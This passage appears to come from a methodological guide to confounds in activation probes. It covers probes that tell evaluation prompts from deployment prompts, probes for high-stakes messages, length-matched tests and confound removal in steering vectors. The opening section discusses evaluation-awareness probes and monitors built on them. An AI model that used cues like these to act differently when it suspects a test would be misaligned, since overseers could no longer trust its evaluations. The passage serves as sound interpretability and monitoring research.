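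An editing error at first hid part of this effect. DeepSeek sometimes filled in the "Answer:" field of the questions it produced, and the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of these rewrites "evaluation". Removing the answers raised the figure to 94% to 95%. A careless edit can therefore make a probe look less dependent on a confound than it is.

Whether the 94.5% are all errors depends on how one defines evaluation. The study labels a prompt by its origin, which the model isn't given. A person who received a question with four options and no context would probably take it for a test too. The format is part of the target property if that property is looking like a test, but it is a confound if the property is the prompt's purpose. In the second case, a monitor built on the standard probe would give false alarms whenever a user pasted in a multiple-choice question.

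The second probe's results are harder to interpret. Training on all four groups cut the error on rewritten user messages from 94.5% to 7.2%, so balancing the format clearly worked. However, the probe was evaluated on a random 20% of the same four groups, and other differences between the groups still correlated with the label. Among the prompts in benchmark format, DeepSeek had rewritten all the user messages and none of the real benchmark questions. Among the casual prompts, the test prompts were shorter and came from a different collection. The probe could have sorted all four groups by recognising DeepSeek's style and MuTual's short lines of dialogue.

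The study also applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used to test AI safety. Neither probe was trained on these sources, and both labelled every prompt "deployment". This counts against the view that the second probe learned a general notion of evaluation, although the requests imitate real misuse and may contain no sign that they belong to a test. Stronger evidence would require having DeepSeek rewrite the benchmark questions too, and testing on both kinds of prompt from sources outside the training data.

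### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

A researcher who varies a possible confound while generating the data can train a probe on one value of it and test on another. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, did this for high-stakes messages, which suggest that an interaction could lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote pairs of high- and low-stakes messages, with instructions to make the two as similar as possible. Across pairs, it varied four attributes:

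- language (English, French, German or Hindi);
- length, from about 20 to about 200 words;
- tone (casual, polite, angry or vulnerable);
- type of text, such as a question or a third-person statement.

McKenzie and colleagues then trained probes on one subset of the messages and tested them on another, for example training only on the French messages and testing on the Hindi ones. None of the four attributes had a significant effect on accuracy.

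This rules out some simple shortcuts. If a probe trained on 20-word messages had learned to label longer messages high-stakes, it would give that label to nearly every 200-word message, and its accuracy would fall to about 50%. A probe that relied on a French phrase would fail in Hindi.

However, testing on separate subsets does not detect a cue that occurs in all of them. GPT-4o tended to express the stakes through particular words, and a classifier using only word counts was 88.9% accurate on the training data. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, while "minor", "simple" and even "whiskers" predicted low stakes. McKenzie and colleagues removed the messages with the most misleading words, but varying the language or tone cannot test for the remaining cues, because GPT-4o could use an equivalent of "emergency" in any language or tone.

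They tested the probe on about 100 difficult hand-written prompts and found that some of these cues had survived. The probe labelled a message about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency". Deleting that word is a small counterfactual edit to the suspected cue instead of the target property. The phrase "minor wound" sometimes lowered the probe's score even when the situation was serious.

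Results on outside data suggest that the probe had learned more than a list of words. Across six other datasets, including medical notes and posts about mental health, the probe scored a random high-stakes text higher than a random low-stakes one about 92% of the time. A classifier based on word frequencies did far worse on the same data. But GPT-4o had labelled both these datasets and the training data, so the probe could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's mistakes. In a manual check, people agreed with GPT-4o's labels about 87% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues had also removed ambiguous cases, which makes the test easier than real use.

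### Comparing texts of equal length

Some target properties correlate so strongly with length that a high probe score is almost uninformative. One is the number of propositions in a sentence, because longer sentences usually contain more. In the corrected version of their study, Li and colleagues trained probes on 5,062 English Wikipedia sentences that human annotators had divided into propositions, and tested them on 539 others. A sentence's token count alone had a correlation of 0.810 with the annotators' proposition count, higher than two of the three probes achieved.

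They used two ways to remove the influence of length. The first is a partial correlation, which asks whether two quantities still go together after accounting for a third. In the usual formula,

$$r_{py\cdot\ell}=\frac{r_{py}-r_{p\ell}\,r_{y\ell}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{p\ell}^2)(1-r_{y\ell}^2)}}$$

where $p$ is the probe's prediction, $y$ the true value and $\ell$ the length. As an invented example, suppose two probes both correlate at 0.80 with the true value, and length correlates with it at 0.81. If the first probe's predictions correlate with length at 0.9, its partial correlation is 0.28. If the second probe's correlate with length at 0.6, its partial correlation is 0.67. The two probes look equally good until length is taken into account.

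The other check needs no assumption about how length affects the prediction. Li and colleagues found 2,341 pairs of test sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions, and measured how often each method put the two sentences in a pair in the right order. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Correlation with human count | Partial correlation | Equal-length pairs in the right order |
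|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.810 | −0.042 | cannot order them |
| CPIDR, a rule-based proposition counter | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Probe on MiniLM (2021) | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B (2025) | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding 4B (2025) | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |

The probes use some information besides length. CPIDR correlated fairly well overall because of length, but it did worse than guessing on equal-length pairs.

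These were ordinary sentences, but the same test works on counterfactual edits. A researcher can select the test pairs whose two texts have the same length and measure how often the probe scores the text with the target property higher. Success shows that the probe has learned something besides length, but not that it ignores length. The toy classifier with weights of (1, 10) would order every equal-length pair correctly, because when length is constant only the target property can change its score.

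Pairs in which the text with the property is shorter reveal the difference. The property adds 1 to this classifier's score and each token adds 0.5, so if the text with the property is just 3 tokens shorter, it gains 1 but loses 1.5, and the classifier chooses the wrong text. The probe built from means, with weights of (1, 0.4), would make this mistake only if that text were more than 50 tokens shorter. Label-preserving pairs of different lengths, kept out of training, measure the same dependence directly.

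Exact matching also becomes harder as texts get longer, because two 300-word reviews are much less likely to have the same number of tokens than two 20-word sentences. The surviving pairs may therefore over-represent short texts, which could hide errors on long ones. In the longest tenth of the Wikipedia sentences (48 to 98 tokens), the three probes underestimated the number of propositions by 1.5 to 2.3 on average.

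### Removing a confound from the finished direction

If a test reveals a confound and new pairs would be expensive, the researcher can try to remove it from the probe. When the confound's direction is known, this takes one subtraction:

$$w' = w-(w^{\top}u)\,u$$

Here $w$ is the probe's direction and $u$ is the confound's direction, scaled to length 1. In the toy example, $w$ is (1, 0.4) and $u$ is (0, 1), so $w'$ is (1, 0). The topic imbalance experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) repaired its skewed steering vector this way, using true topic labels.

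The paper's own method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, doesn't need to know the confound's direction. It needs texts about several other concepts, and assumes that variation they share with the target concept is unwanted. It starts with the target's mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means. Then it computes

$$A_t=S_t-\frac{r}{|\mathcal N_t|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal N_t}S_c$$

where $S_c$ measures how far the texts for concept $c$ spread from that overall average in every direction, $\mathcal N_t$ is the set of other concepts, and $r$ sets how strongly to penalise shared variation. The method finds the $k$ directions in which $A_t$ is largest, known as its leading eigenvectors, and keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along them.

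Suppose that in a simplified two-dimensional case, the target texts have a spread of 1.2 along the target axis and 0.9 along the topic axis, and the other concepts have average spreads of 0.2 and 0.9. With $r=1$, the differences are 1.0 and 0. If the method keeps one direction, it keeps the target axis, and a steering vector of (1, 0.4) becomes (1, 0).

On the topic-skewed data, Contrastive Covariance Steering scored 0.543 without using topic labels, which is 88% of its score on the balanced data. The uncorrected vector scored 0.306, and the vector repaired with true labels scored 0.583. The vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction fell from 0.849 to 0.071, so the method removed nearly all of the planted confound.

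This is good evidence for steering vectors, but the experiments did not measure probe accuracy. A typical probe dataset also lacks the other concepts that the method needs. If it has only two classes of equal weight, texts with the property and texts without it, both class means are equally far from the overall average. Their displacement adds the same term to both spreads, and the term cancels when $r=1$. The remainder reflects only how much the texts vary within each class, which may have little to do with the target property.

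More concepts help only if they share the confound. If one editor wrote the texts for every concept and always made them tidier, subtracting the overall average removes the tidiness. If the editor tidied only the formal texts, the method cannot separate tidiness from formality and may keep both.

The opposite risk is that the method removes part of the target. Suppose making a text more formal moves its activations by (0.8, 0.6), where the second number is courtesy, and several of the other concepts also involve courtesy. Removing the shared direction leaves (0.8, 0), which is 37 degrees from the original. This improves the probe if courtesy is off-target, but makes it worse if the definition of formality includes courtesy.

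An experiment that varied the number of other concepts is consistent with this risk. Steering improved markedly with 5 to 10 of them, peaked at 20 and declined at 50. The paper suggests that a large set may introduce noise or concepts correlated with the target, but the experiment doesn't show which caused the decline. The best values of $k$ and $r$ also varied between concepts. Someone adapting the method to a probe would have to choose them on data without the confound, because settings that kept the confound would score better on data that contained it.

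Pairs matched on the confound can help detect whether a correction has removed target information. If both texts in every pair have the same topic, topic cannot help the probe tell them apart, so removing topic information should not lower the probe's accuracy. If accuracy on these pairs falls, the correction has probably removed part of the target property too.
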